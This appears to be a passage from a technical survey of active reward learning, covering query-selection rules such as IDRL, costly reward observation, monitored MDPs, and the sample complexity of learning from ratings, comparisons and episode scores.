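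Suppose the food robot considers two rewards equally likely. The first gives the returns from before, 7 for the apple route and 5 for the corn route. The second assigns 2 each to the cherry and the apple and 6 to the corn, so the apple route returns 4 and the corn route 8. Choosing the wrong route loses 2 under the first reward and 4 under the second, so the score is ½ · ½ · (2 + 4) = 1.5. Two rewards that differ only in the value of the cherry have the same best route, so their score is zero.

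The agent can use this rule only to compare whole trajectories from the candidate policies, not to ask for a rating of the apple. Lindner and colleagues found that maximum regret did worse in their experiments than Wilde, Kulić and Smith had reported, but they could not find out why because the original code was not public.

### Information Directed Reward Learning

The most direct approach would be to ask the question that gives the most information about which policy is optimal. Lindner and colleagues reject this because an agent cannot keep a probability for every possible policy. It would also spend questions on telling apart policies with almost the same return. Their method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), works with a short list of candidate policies and asks about the difference in return between two of them. The agent repeats these steps:

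1. It draws several reward functions at random from the posterior, usually five, and computes the best policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
2. For every pair of candidates, it computes how uncertain it is about the difference in their returns, and picks the pair with the greatest uncertainty.
3. For every possible question, it computes how uncertain this difference would still be after an answer, and asks the question that leaves the least uncertainty.
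4. It updates the posterior with the answer.

When the questions run out, the agent trains a final policy on the mean of the posterior.

The return of a policy is the sum, over all states, of the reward of the state times how often the policy visits it. The difference in return between two policies therefore depends only on states that one visits more often than the other. In the food example, both routes collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the difference is

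D = (cherry + apple) − (cherry + corn) = apple − corn.

With a Gaussian process and numerical answers, D has a bell-shaped distribution, and its variance measures the agent's uncertainty. An answer y reduces this variance to

Var(D) − Cov(D, y)² / Var(y),

where Cov(D, y) is the covariance, which measures how strongly the answer varies together with the difference. Suppose the robot's beliefs about the four foods are independent, each with variance 1, and the person's ratings contain no noise. D then starts with a variance of 1 + 1 = 2.

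| Question | Covariance with D | Variance of D afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the cherry | 0 | 2 |
| Rate the pear | 0 | 2 |
| Rate the apple | 1 | 1 |
| Rate the corn | −1 | 1 |

The robot asks about the apple and the corn, in either order. After these two ratings, the variance is zero and the robot knows which route is better. It would still need only two ratings if there were 100 foods.

The same formula works when ratings are noisy or preferences are correlated. If each rating had noise with variance 1, asking about the apple would reduce the variance of D only to 1.5. If people who like pears also tend to like apples, with a correlation of 0.8, asking about the pear would reduce it from 2 to 1.36. So if the robot cannot ask about the apple or the corn, the pear is worth asking about even though neither route collects it.

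The expert's actual answers do not appear in this formula, so if the list of candidate policies never changed, the agent could choose all its questions in advance, as Kong and Yang's agent does. Answers influence later questions only because the agent draws new candidates from the updated posterior.

Drawing new candidates also corrects a weakness in step 2. The variance of D doesn't depend on which policy looks better, so an agent could ask about a pair where one policy is certainly better but by an unknown amount. A policy that is almost certainly worse will rarely be the best one for a randomly drawn reward, so it soon drops off the list of candidates.

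Lindner and colleagues show that IDRL's formulas closely resemble those of RAGE, an algorithm with guarantees for a simpler problem. The resemblance makes IDRL plausible, but RAGE's guarantees do not apply to it, and the paper does not prove a limit on the number of queries IDRL needs.

### What the experiments found

Lindner and colleagues began with small environments, where it was feasible to include expected policy divergence. They left out maximum regret because it needs comparisons of whole trajectories, and their questions concerned single states or pairs of states. In the Chain environment, the agent moves along a row of 20 states and cannot control its movement in the first ten. The rewards of those ten states cannot affect its choice of policy, so questions about them are mostly wasted. The Junction environment has one path with a constant reward of 0.8 and another with a higher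 peak but a lower average. An agent that looks for the highest reward would ask about the wrong path. In these environments and in larger grids with ten kinds of object, IDRL used the same number of queries as the other rules tested and found better policies, although its reward model was usually less accurate over the whole environment.

In a driving simulation where the queries were comparisons of trajectories, IDRL did only slightly better than choosing queries by how much information they give about the reward. Lindner attributes the small gap to the simplicity of the environment.

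The largest gains came from a task in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A robot, either a swimmer or a four-legged "ant", had to move forward along a corridor of 13 cells and stop at a goal. The expert rated short clips by how fast the robot was moving towards the goal. The table shows the average regret after 20 ratings. Expected improvement is a standard rule for finding behaviour likely to beat the best rating so far.

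| Rule | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, updated twice | 5.1 | 8 |
| IDRL, updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

IDRL's regret was about one fifth that of random choice for the swimmer and one seventh for the ant. It first chose clips near the starting point, then clips further along the corridor as the robot learned to move. The other rules spread their questions over the whole corridor. The reward model had three unknown numbers for each cell, 39 in all, so 20 ratings were too few to learn them all, and concentrating on the relevant cells had a large effect.

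The two rules designed to learn about the reward did no better than random choice here. The test left out the other rules that take the policy into account, because expected policy divergence required too much computation and maximum regret does not work with ratings. The table therefore shows that IDRL does better than rules that ignore the policy, but does not compare it with its closest alternatives.

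IDRL's gain also took about 40 hours of computing, compared with two to three for the other rules. With 20 questions, this is about two hours per question, so the expert could not have answered them all in one sitting. Updating the candidates only once shortened the run to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, but regret was much higher than with 20 updates, though still lower than with random choice. Four updates were nearly as good as 20 for the swimmer but not for the ant. The method in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* avoids some of the waiting by choosing several questions at a time.

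A Gaussian process becomes impractical for more complicated rewards, so Lindner and colleagues also built a version with a neural network. It treats the network's last layer as uncertain and the other layers as fixed, and it keeps training the same three candidate policies instead of computing new ones from scratch. They tested it on eight standard MuJoCo tasks with 1,400 clip comparisons. Averaged over the tasks, it learned good policies faster than methods that chose queries at random or by how much they would reveal about the reward.

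Results varied by task. IDRL was clearly better than the other rules on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and about equal to them on Walker2d, a two-legged one. It was worse than random choice on a few tasks, including HalfCheetah, a running robot. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the HalfCheetah result, since Lindner and colleagues tuned the method on that task. With only five runs per task, some of the differences may be due to chance.

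Another possible cause is the pool of questions, which was usually larger for IDRL than for the other rules because IDRL could also show the expert clips from its candidate policies. These clips generally helped, but IDRL did better without them on the Swimmer task. Lindner and colleagues suspect that much of the variation came from which questions were available rather than from how the agent chose among them.

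Lindner and colleagues name several limits. IDRL finds a good policy for only one environment. If someone removed a wall and the food robot could reach the pear, it would not know whether the person likes pears, whereas a robot that had asked about every food would. They suggest choosing questions for a range of environments, but did not test this. They also assume that acting in the environment takes few resources. All the answers came from simulated experts, so the experiments do not show whether people find IDRL's questions easy to answer. Lindner and colleagues present the method as an addition to existing ones, for cases where answers are harder to get than computation.

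### Better estimates of uncertainty

Every rule except random choice depends on a good estimate of what the agent does not know, which is hard to compute for neural networks. A full Gaussian posterior over a network with 5,000 weights needs a table of 25 million variances and covariances. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* introduces Preference EKF, a method that needs less computation. It first trains the network on eight answers and records how the weights move, then lets them vary only along the 200 main directions of this movement, which reduces the table to 40,000 entries. After each new answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking an uncertain quantity, updates the posterior without going back to the old answers.

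The study compared this with four other ways of estimating uncertainty on 12 control tasks, with 60 further comparisons per task. The networks had two layers of 64 units, far smaller than the language models covered in a later section. All the methods chose questions by how much information the answers were likely to give about the reward, and a simulated expert who made some mistakes answered them. Preference EKF predicted new comparisons at least as well as the others. It took about 12 minutes, roughly a fifth as long as an ensemble, which trains five separate networks and measures how much they disagree. The slowest method took 13 hours.

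On these tasks, choosing the questions mattered less than having a better reward model. The study measured how quickly each method's predictions improved with chosen questions and with random ones. Choosing raised this measure by 0.12 for the ensemble, a clear gain, but by only 0.01 for Preference EKF, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). It gave no improvement for dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network. When both used chosen questions, Preference EKF scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble, so even with random questions it beat the ensemble with chosen ones by about 0.04.

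The rule for choosing questions also mattered. Preference EKF did no better than with random questions when the agent asked about the pairs on which the predictions of sampled reward models differed most, or about the pairs whose answers were hardest to predict.

A further test used answers from real people recruited through crowdsourcing. None of the five methods did better with chosen questions than with random ones, and none predicted the answers well. The study suggests that the answers mixed the preferences of many people, whereas Preference EKF assumes a single expert. The test does not show whether choosing questions would have helped with one consistent person.

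The differences between the reward models also largely disappeared once the agents trained policies on them. These policies were as good as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. This is a weak test of the reward models because the agents learned only from recorded behaviour. When the recordings show skilled behaviour, an agent can do well by imitating them and largely ignoring the reward. The study did not include IDRL or any other rule that takes the policy into account, so it leaves open whether such a rule would gain more from a better estimate of uncertainty.

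## When is an answer worth its price, and what if some rewards can never be asked about?

The selection rules above determine which question an agent asks next, but a designer fixes the number of questions in advance. Krueger and colleagues leave that number to the agent and charge it for every answer. In their setting, active reinforcement learning, the agent chooses an action at each step and also chooses whether to see the resulting reward. It earns the reward either way, but seeing it costs a fixed amount c. The agent tries to maximise

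total reward − c × (number of rewards seen).

Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give the example of a medical trial of two cheap treatments, where having doctors assess whether a treatment worked costs £5,000 for each additional patient. The assessment does not affect whether the patient recovers. After 200 patients the treatments look almost equally good, and the organisers must decide whether to keep paying for assessments. To decide, they need to express the price and the reward in the same units. If they value a recovery at £50,000, the price of an assessment is equivalent to 0.1 recoveries.

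### Why the usual exploration rules fail

The trial is a bandit, a problem in which an agent chooses among the same K actions, called arms, in each of n rounds. Each arm has an unknown average reward. The agent also chooses whether to pay, so it has 2K options in each round.

Paying for an answer is never the best option for the current round, because pulling the same arm without paying earns c more. Several standard exploration rules therefore fail. An optimistic agent assumes that poorly known arms have high rewards, and an agent that uses Thompson sampling draws one set of rewards at random from its posterior. Both then act as if those rewards were known, so they have no reason to pay for answers. An agent that starts with random actions pays at first, but stops once it learns that every paid option is worth c less than the same arm without payment.

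If the agent instead compared c with the value of one more answer, it would stop too early. Say treatment A has worked for 12 of 20 assessed patients and treatment B for 8 of 20. Starting from a uniform prior, the estimated success rates are 59% and 41%. One more success would raise B only to 43%, and one more failure would lower A only to 57%. Thirty more answers might well change the choice of treatment, but no single answer can, so one more appears to be worth nothing even with thousands of patients still to treat.

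The agent therefore has to value a whole series of questions. An exact calculation has to cover about n^(2K) possible states of knowledge, which is a trillion for two treatments and 1,000 patients. For a bandit, though, the best plan is to pay for every reward up to some round and never again, so the only difficulty is deciding when to stop. If the agent declines to pay once, it knows no more in the next round and has less time left to use an answer, so paying is even less worthwhile.

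### Why regret grows as n^(2/3)

Regret in this setting is summed over all n rounds and includes the payments:

Regret = E[sum over rounds of (μ* − R + cQ)],

where μ* is the average reward of the best arm, R is the reward in that round, and Q is 1 if the agent pays and 0 otherwise. When rewards are free to see, the worst-case regret of a good algorithm grows as n^(1/2). With a price it grows as n^(2/3), because it costs more to tell two similar arms apart.

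If the averages of two arms differ by g, the agent needs about 1/g² observations to find the better one. When observations are free, each try of the worse arm loses only g, so the total loss is about 1/g. When each observation costs c, regardless of g, the total is about c/g². An agent that never identifies the better arm may lose g in every round, or g·n over n rounds. The hardest gap is the one at which c/g² equals g·n. The table leaves out constants.

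| | Free observations | Price c |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of finding the better arm | 1/g | c/g² |
| Hardest gap g | 1/n^(1/2) | (c/n)^(1/3) |
| Regret at that gap | n^(1/2) | c^(1/3) · n^(2/3) |
| Regret for n = 1,000,000 and c = 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Krueger and colleagues take the rate from the theory of partial monitoring, which studies agents that receive some signal instead of their payoff. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) proved that, apart from some degenerate cases, games with two outcomes fall into four classes according to their worst-case regret. Regret is zero in "trivial" games, grows as n^(1/2) in "easy" ones, as n^(2/3) in "hard" ones and in proportion to n in "hopeless" ones. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) reports that the same classes cover games with any finite number of outcomes.

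*On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) explains the classes by how much the agent must lose to get information. It loses little in easy games and a lot in hard ones, and in hopeless games it cannot get the information it needs. Ordinary bandits are easy because the agent learns about two good arms by playing them. Active bandits are hard because any option that reveals something loses at least c more than the best one.

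The rate describes very long runs and is little help in deciding how to handle a particular price. When the price c is 0, the problem is an ordinary bandit. When the price is very high, the agent may do best to ask nothing and rely on its prior beliefs.

### Two rules for when to stop

For bandits, Krueger and colleagues propose the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent pays for the next answer only if

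c · m < α · (expected regret from committing to the current favourite now),

where m estimates how many answers in a row it would take for the second-best arm to catch up, and α is a constant that the designer tunes. With two arms, m is 2 · ((T + 1) · g)², rounded up, where T is the number of answers about the weaker arm and g is its estimated shortfall.

In the trial, T is 20 and g is 0.18, which gives m = 30. At a price of 0.1 recoveries each, thirty answers come to 3 recoveries. Given the uncertainty in the two estimates, committing to treatment A now would lose about 0.007 recoveries per patient on average. With α = 1, the organisers should therefore keep asking as long as more than about 400 patients remain.

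In simulations with 10,000 rounds and prices of 2 and 50, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it was less sensitive to the price. Two of the alternatives sometimes did badly because they ignored the price.

In an environment with many states, the agent also has to decide which rewards are worth paying for. Krueger and colleagues estimate the value of information (VOI) of each state-action pair by comparing two agents, one of which knows the reward of that pair:

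VOI = E[return of the informed agent − return of the uninformed agent].

The agent then pays for the reward of that pair on its first N visits, where

N = k · (episodes left) · VOI / c

and k sets how eager it is to ask. If knowing a reward is worth 0.01 per episode and 4,096 episodes remain, then with k = 1 the agent asks 41 times at a price of 1 and four times at a price of 10.

The "long-Y" environment, a corridor that splits into two branches at the far end, illustrates the rule. Both routes include the corridor, so its rewards, like the cherry in the food example, cannot affect the agent's choice. Their VOI is zero, and the agent should ask only about the two end states. The agent must know the layout to recognise unavoidable states, but it can learn the layout without a query cost, which applies only to rewards.

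Agents that used VOI did better in the long-Y environment than agents that treated all states alike. On a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, the VOI agents earned more reward but asked for too many answers, and a method that used simulations to pick a single N for all states did better overall. An agent that never asked also did very well on the chain when the price of an answer was 10. The formula values one reward at a time and assumes that the agent would learn it exactly, but a real answer is a single noisy sample. Krueger and colleagues caution that these tests are not a rigorous evaluation.

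### Planning questions with tree search

Schulze and Evans treat the agent's knowledge as part of its state. Asking for an answer then becomes an ordinary action that moves the agent to a better-informed state, and a planning algorithm can weigh its later benefits against c. There are too many of these states to solve the problem exactly, so Schulze and Evans use tree search, in which the agent simulates many possible futures and picks the action with the best average result.

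BAMCP, an existing algorithm of this type, requested far too few answers. A simulated answer is valuable only if the simulated agent uses it later, but BAMCP finishes each simulation with a policy trained only on real answers. Simulated answers therefore appeared useless, so the agent requested few real ones and the policy never improved. The new version, BAMCP++, also trains this policy on the simulated answers. It averages several simulations before evaluating an option, so that one unlucky run does not rule out asking. With unlimited simulations, its choices would converge to the best possible given the agent's prior beliefs.

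Schulze and Evans compared BAMCP++ with the mind-changing rule, adapted to environments with several states, and with First-N, under which the agent pays to see the reward on the first N visits to each state-action pair. The price was 0.5 per observation. In Late Fork the choice comes at the end of a corridor, as in the long-Y environment. In Early Fork it comes at the start, so every later reward matters. The table shows the average total return after deducting payments.

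| Environment | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing rule | First-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random environments | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late Fork, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Early Fork, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Late Fork, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
| Early Fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

Tree search did best over 30 episodes and in the random environments, but First-N did best in both Fork environments over 50 episodes. Longer tasks have many more possible futures, and the agent still ran only 200,000 simulations per decision. More episodes also give the agent longer to benefit from its answers, so a few wasted questions matter less. The tests somewhat favoured First-N because the rewards were about equally noisy everywhere, so one value of N could suit every state.

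### When a monitor controls what the agent sees

In active reinforcement learning, every question gets an answer. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) considers a household robot that gets feedback only when its owner is at home or when it is near a working sensor. The paper adds a second process, the monitor, to the environment. The monitor has its own states (such as whether the owner is at home), actions (such as asking for feedback) and rewards, which are often negative. At each step the agent sees either the environment's reward or a symbol meaning that no reward is visible. It tries to maximise the discounted sum of both kinds of reward, including environment rewards it does not see. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which asking always reveals the environment's reward and the monitor's reward for asking is −c.

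The monitor affects what the agent sees but not how good its behaviour is. If the robot spills water in an empty house, the reward is as low as if the owner were watching. The framework also allows monitors that distort rewards, but the results below assume any visible reward is true. A later section covers experts who see only part of the behaviour and misjudge it.

An agent that mishandles missing rewards can end up monitoring forever, despite the penalty. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026), a simulated robot earned 1 for watering a dry plant and could give up 0.2 per step to see its rewards. When the robot counted unseen rewards as zero, watering without monitoring seemed worthless, and it learned to monitor at every step. When it discarded the steps without a visible reward, it kept monitoring whenever it watered a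 plant. When it filled in the missing rewards with a learned reward model, it soon stopped monitoring and watered the plants almost optimally.

A reward model helps only if the agent sees enough rewards to train it. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin nearby, a large coin further away, and a button that makes the coins' rewards visible but carries a penalty. An optimistic agent expects a high reward from both coins and walks to the nearer one. Because the reward there is hidden, the agent has no reason to lower its expectation, and it returns to the small coin forever.

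Their solution, directed exploration, bases exploration on visit counts instead of expected rewards. If the agent has tried some combination of state and action too rarely for the time elapsed, it goes and tries it; otherwise it follows the best policy it has found. Pressing the button is one such combination, so the agent eventually presses it. They proved that the agent's behaviour converges to an optimal policy if it can reach every state, every reward is visible under some condition, and the monitor never shows a false reward. They did not prove how long this takes.

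### Rewards that the agent can never see

If some reward is never visible, even unlimited exploration may not reveal the best policy. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that can go left, up or right. The agent knows that gold is above and a snake is on the right. On the left is either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which, even after going there. In a larger environment in the same paper, gold is worth 0.1, treasure 1 and a snake −10.

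The minimax-optimal policy is the best policy if every reward that can never be observed takes its lowest possible value. Going left then counts as −10, so the agent goes up. If the treasure is on the left, the agent loses 0.9 each time and never finds out. An agent that maximised its expected reward would instead go left if it believed the treasure was more than about 92% likely to be there. No observation could test that belief, so the agent's choice would depend entirely on its prior.

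The agent has to learn which rewards it can never see. An agent that is always optimistic about unseen rewards keeps returning to the left, while one that is pessimistic from the start also avoids actions whose rewards are visible only occasionally. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternate between episodes in which the agent looks for rewards it has never seen and episodes in which it follows the best policy under pessimistic assumptions.

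The search concentrates on actions whose rewards might still become visible. After n attempts without a visible reward, the algorithm bounds the chance of seeing one on the next attempt by

1 − e^(−β/n),

where β sets the level of confidence. With β = 3, which corresponds to 95% confidence, the bound is about 10% after 30 failed attempts and 1% after 300. The agent therefore gradually loses interest in rewards that never appear.

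They proved that, with high probability, the policy is within ε of minimax-optimal on all but about

S · A · H / (ε³ · (1 − γ)⁵ · ρ)

environment steps, up to constants and logarithms. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, counting those of the monitor, H is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. If a monitor shows some reward only 5% of the time, the bound is 20 times as large as if it always showed it. Kazemipour and colleagues also proved a lower bound for bandits which indicates that this factor is essentially unavoidable. The formula does not give realistic step counts, though. At γ = 0.99, the value in their experiments, the discount term alone is ten billion.

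The larger environment also contained cells with a hidden reward of −10, and a button that switched monitoring on for a penalty of 0.2 per step. The agent learned the minimax-optimal policy even when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time. An agent using directed exploration kept visiting the hidden cells because its initial random guesses about them never changed. Kazemipour and colleagues note that pessimistic initial guesses would solve this. When they told their own agent how the 5% monitor worked, it needed about 30% fewer steps. Across 48 benchmark tasks, their method did better than directed exploration on 43 and about equally well on five. The hidden cells were as bad as the agent assumed, so the experiment does not measure how much reward a pessimistic agent would miss when a hidden reward is good.

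These methods treat the reward of each state as unrelated to the others. Mohammedalamen and Bowling instead used a neural network as the reward model and monitored only the left half of a room. The agent could not rule out from its observations that plants on the right should stay dry, but it watered both halves about equally well because the network predicted similar rewards for similar plants. This generalisation failed when they added cacti to the right half and penalised watering them. The agent watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, even though the cacti looked different.

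A more cautious version of the agent optimised its policy for the most pessimistic of ten reward models, drawn at random from 500 trained models. The ordinary agent watered one unfamiliar type of plant about four times per episode, though this varied widely between runs. The cautious agent watered it about 80% less often and continued to water familiar plants. The monitored half contained cacti, so the agent had evidence that some plants should not be watered. If it had seen only plants that needed water, all 500 models might have predicted a reward for watering any plant, and using the most pessimistic would have made little difference.

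## Do ratings, comparisons and whole-episode scores teach equally much?

Ratings, comparisons and whole-episode scores can all lead an agent to a near-optimal policy. For most of them, the number of answers needed grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the allowed regret, but the factors that multiply 1/ε² differ enormously. If one trajectory is far better than another, a comparison reveals little about how much better it is. A score for a whole episode does not show which step earned it. Depending on the environment, this missing information barely affects learning or makes it practically impossible.

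### Turning comparisons into rewards

An agent that receives only comparisons can still use an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm if a program converts the comparisons into numbers. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, describe such a program, which sits between the algorithm and the expert:

1. The agent acts at random once and keeps the result as a fixed reference trajectory.
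2. When the algorithm needs the reward of another trajectory, the program looks at all reward functions that fit the answers so far. If they nearly agree on how much better this trajectory is than the reference, it returns that difference without a query.
3. Otherwise, it asks the expert to compare the two trajectories many times and converts the share of wins into a difference in reward.
4. It discards the reward functions that do not fit the new result.

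Suppose the food robot uses the corn route as its reference and gives it a reward of 0. If the person prefers the apple route to the corn route 88 times out of 100, the Bradley–Terry model implies a difference in reward of ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. The robot gives the apple route a reward of 2. The true rewards are 7 for the apple route and 5 for the corn route, but subtracting 5 from every route's reward does not change which route is best.

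The number of queries is at most about

d² / (α² · g²),

up to constants and logarithms. Here d is the eluder dimension of the possible rewards, and g is the error in the rewards that the learning algorithm can tolerate. The link function turns a difference in reward into a probability of choosing one option, and α is its smallest slope. The formula resembles Kong and Yang's, with α · g in place of the margin Δ. Comparisons therefore need no margin, but g shrinks with ε, so halving the allowed regret takes four times as many answers.

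The number of environment steps stays the same as with ordinary rewards. Whether the agent needs fewer answers than steps depends on how simple the reward is. Suppose an environment has 100 state-action pairs and ten-step episodes, and the expert compares single state-action pairs. If the pairs all have unrelated rewards, the bounds of Wang and colleagues allow at least 160 comparisons per episode, or 16 per step. If the reward is a weighted sum of five features, the same calculation gives about 0.4 comparisons per episode. These figures leave out constants and use the steepest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve, 1/4.

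The conversion also requires a known link function that is not flat. Wang and colleagues proved that an agent that does not know the link function may be unable to identify the best policy, even when only two link functions are possible. An expert who never errs causes a similar problem. Suppose the expert likes the apple best, then the corn, then the pear, and the robot must choose between a certain corn and an even chance of the apple or the pear. The robot can learn the order of the three foods from perfectly consistent answers, but not whether the corn is worth more than the average of the other two. The conversion works only because the expert sometimes picks the worse option, and less often when the difference in value is large.

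Asking the expert to rank K trajectories could reduce the number of queries by a factor of about K, because one ranking contains K/2 comparisons between non-overlapping pairs. The proof treats these comparisons as independent, even when the list contains several copies of the same two trajectories. Wang and colleagues doubt that a person would rank the copies independently.

In *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024) also compare the agent's trajectories with those of a baseline policy. Their algorithm estimates the reward from a batch of comparisons, then keeps that estimate fixed during many rounds of policy training. Those rounds use many environment steps but no answers, and the researchers say this is why human feedback can be such a small share of the data.

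### Choosing all the comparisons in advance

In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) let the agent explore before it queries the expert, as Kong and Yang do. The agent first learns how the environment responds to its actions. It then builds a list of policy pairs, describing each policy by the average features of its trajectories, such as how much of each food it collects. It repeatedly adds the two policies that differ most in directions the list does not yet cover. Finally, it runs both policies in each pair once, sends all the resulting pairs of trajectories to the expert to compare, fits a reward to the answers by maximum likelihood and plans a policy. Because the agent sends all the pairs at once, several experts can share the work.

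For a reward that is a weighted sum of d features, this takes about

κ² · d² / ε²

comparisons, leaving out factors for the length of the episode and the size of the features and weights. The number κ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the link function. The formula does not contain the number of states. An earlier algorithm that asked for comparisons while exploring had a bound of (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² for both trajectories and answers, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, ten actions, ten features and returns between 0 and 1, exploring first reduces the bound on answers from about 1,000,000/ε² to 2,600/ε². The bound on trajectories stays the same.

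The weakness of the formula is κ, which equals 2 + eʳ + e⁻ʳ if returns lie between 0 and r. That is about 5 for r = 1, 150 for r = 5 and 22,000 for r = 10. Since the bound contains κ², raising r from 1 to 5 multiplies it by almost 900. κ grows this fast because an expert who compares very different trajectories nearly always gives the same answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better trajectory wins 98.2% of the time if the returns differ by 4, and 99.3% if they differ by 5. Telling these two cases apart takes more than 20 times as many answers as telling a difference of 0 from a difference of 1.

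*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) has a similar exponential factor in its bound for comparisons and attributes it to the Bradley–Terry model, not to the proof. But the factor describes the worst pair of trajectories. An agent that has already found fairly good behaviour could ask the expert to compare it with similar behaviour, where the expert's choices are more informative. A bound based on κ does not account for this.

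Zhan and colleagues avoid the worst pairs by having the expert compare two actions in the same state. Two 100-step episodes might differ in return by 100, while a single wrong action might lower the return by only 2 if the best policy can recover from it. κ then depends on the difference of 2 and is less than 10. But the expert must judge each action by what would happen if the agent behaved optimally afterwards, which is much harder than comparing two finished episodes.

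### Dividing a score among the steps

If the expert scores only whole episodes, the agent has to work out how much each step contributed. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) treats each score as an equation whose unknowns are the rewards of the state-action pairs and whose coefficients are the number of times the agent visited each pair. Suppose the food robot learns that the cherry and the apple score 7 together, and the cherry and the corn score 5. These two equations do not determine the reward for any single food. If a third route collects the apple and the corn for a score of 8, the rewards must be 2 for the cherry, 5 for the apple and 3 for the corn.

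Real scores are noisy, so the agent estimates the rewards by least squares. Each score contains the noise of every step, so with ten equally noisy steps its variance is ten times that of a single reward. Efroni and colleagues proved that when the agent knows the transitions, its total regret over K episodes grows as S·A·H·√K, where H is the number of steps per episode. Bringing the average regret below ε therefore takes about S²A²H²/ε² scores. The algorithm that achieves this must solve a computationally hard problem before every episode. A practical version based on Thompson sampling has a bound larger by a factor of S·A.

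An agent could use a basic policy-gradient method without dividing each episode's score among its steps. Efroni and colleagues point out that the number of episodes needed may then grow exponentially with H if good behaviour is hard to find.

Some judgements cannot be divided among steps. The person might want either the apple or the corn but dislike getting both, which no rating of separate foods can express. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021), the expert only labels each whole episode good or bad. The probability of "good" is a logistic function of a weighted sum of features, and a feature may describe the entire trajectory. Regret again grows as √K, so the number of labels needed grows as 1/ε², multiplied by κ and by powers of S, A, H and the number of features. This κ can also grow exponentially with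 the size of the weights. The best action may depend on everything the agent has done so far, which makes planning hard. The paper gives an efficient algorithm only when the features add up over steps and the agent can explore all of them.

### When is a score for the outcome as good as a score for every step?

In language-model training, process supervision means giving feedback on every step of a solution, which takes more work than judging only the result, as in outcome supervision. Jia and colleagues studied whether this extra work is necessary when the agent learns from recorded trajectories. They use least squares to fit a reward for each step to the total scores, then pass these rewards to any algorithm that expects step-by-step feedback.

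The fitted reward could be too high on one step and too low on another, with the errors cancelling in every recorded total. They may not cancel under a new policy that combines the steps differently. A simple argument would therefore require the recordings to cover whole trajectories, which is much harder than covering single actions. If the recording policy chose at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, it would take any particular sequence of actions in about one in a million episodes, but any single action at a given step in half of them.

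Jia and colleagues proved that covering individual state-action pairs is enough. To see why, suppose the agent can enter a junction from the north or south and leave to the east or west. If the fitted reward is 0.5 too high for the north entrance and 0.5 too low for the east exit, the total for north–east is right. The recording policy's choice of exit depends only on the current state, so the recordings also contain the other three combinations. For all four totals to be right, both entrances must be 0.5 too high and both exits 0.5 too low. The errors then cancel on every route through the junction, including those a new policy takes more often.

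Learning from outcome scores takes about H³ · C · log M / ε² scored trajectories, where M is the number of candidate reward functions and C is the largest factor by which any policy under consideration visits a state-action pair more often than the recording policy did. Learning from step-by-step rewards also requires a number of trajectories that grows as C/ε² in the worst case, so outcome scores increase the number needed by at most a power of H.

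This result has little bearing on language models that write one token at a time. The state is then the whole text so far, so different beginnings never lead to the same state. Covering the state-action pairs therefore becomes the same as covering whole responses, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extended the analysis to agents that explore for themselves. They assume that a single distribution over state-action pairs covers every policy reasonably well, and measure how well with a number called coverability. The agent then needs about C·d·H³/ε² scored episodes, where C is the coverability and d measures the complexity of the reward and value functions. This is within a factor of about H of what a standard algorithm needs with step-by-step rewards. Comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model give a bound of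 the same form, with an extra factor that grows exponentially with how sharply the expert distinguishes returns.

The usual cycle of fitting a reward model and then improving the policy can fail here. Chen and colleagues constructed a two-step example in which only the second action matters:

| | Total for action a | Total for action b |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Wrong model | 0.38 | 0.39 |

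An agent that has tried only b cannot tell the two models apart. If it settles on the wrong one, b looks best, so it keeps choosing b and never collects the evidence that would correct it. It loses only 0.01 per episode, but the loss continues indefinitely. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward model and the value estimates together and favouring combinations that predict a high return. It would adopt the model that predicts 0.40 and try a, which would test that prediction. Methods that explore before fitting a reward, such as Kong and Yang's, do not depend on a fitted model to generate their data.

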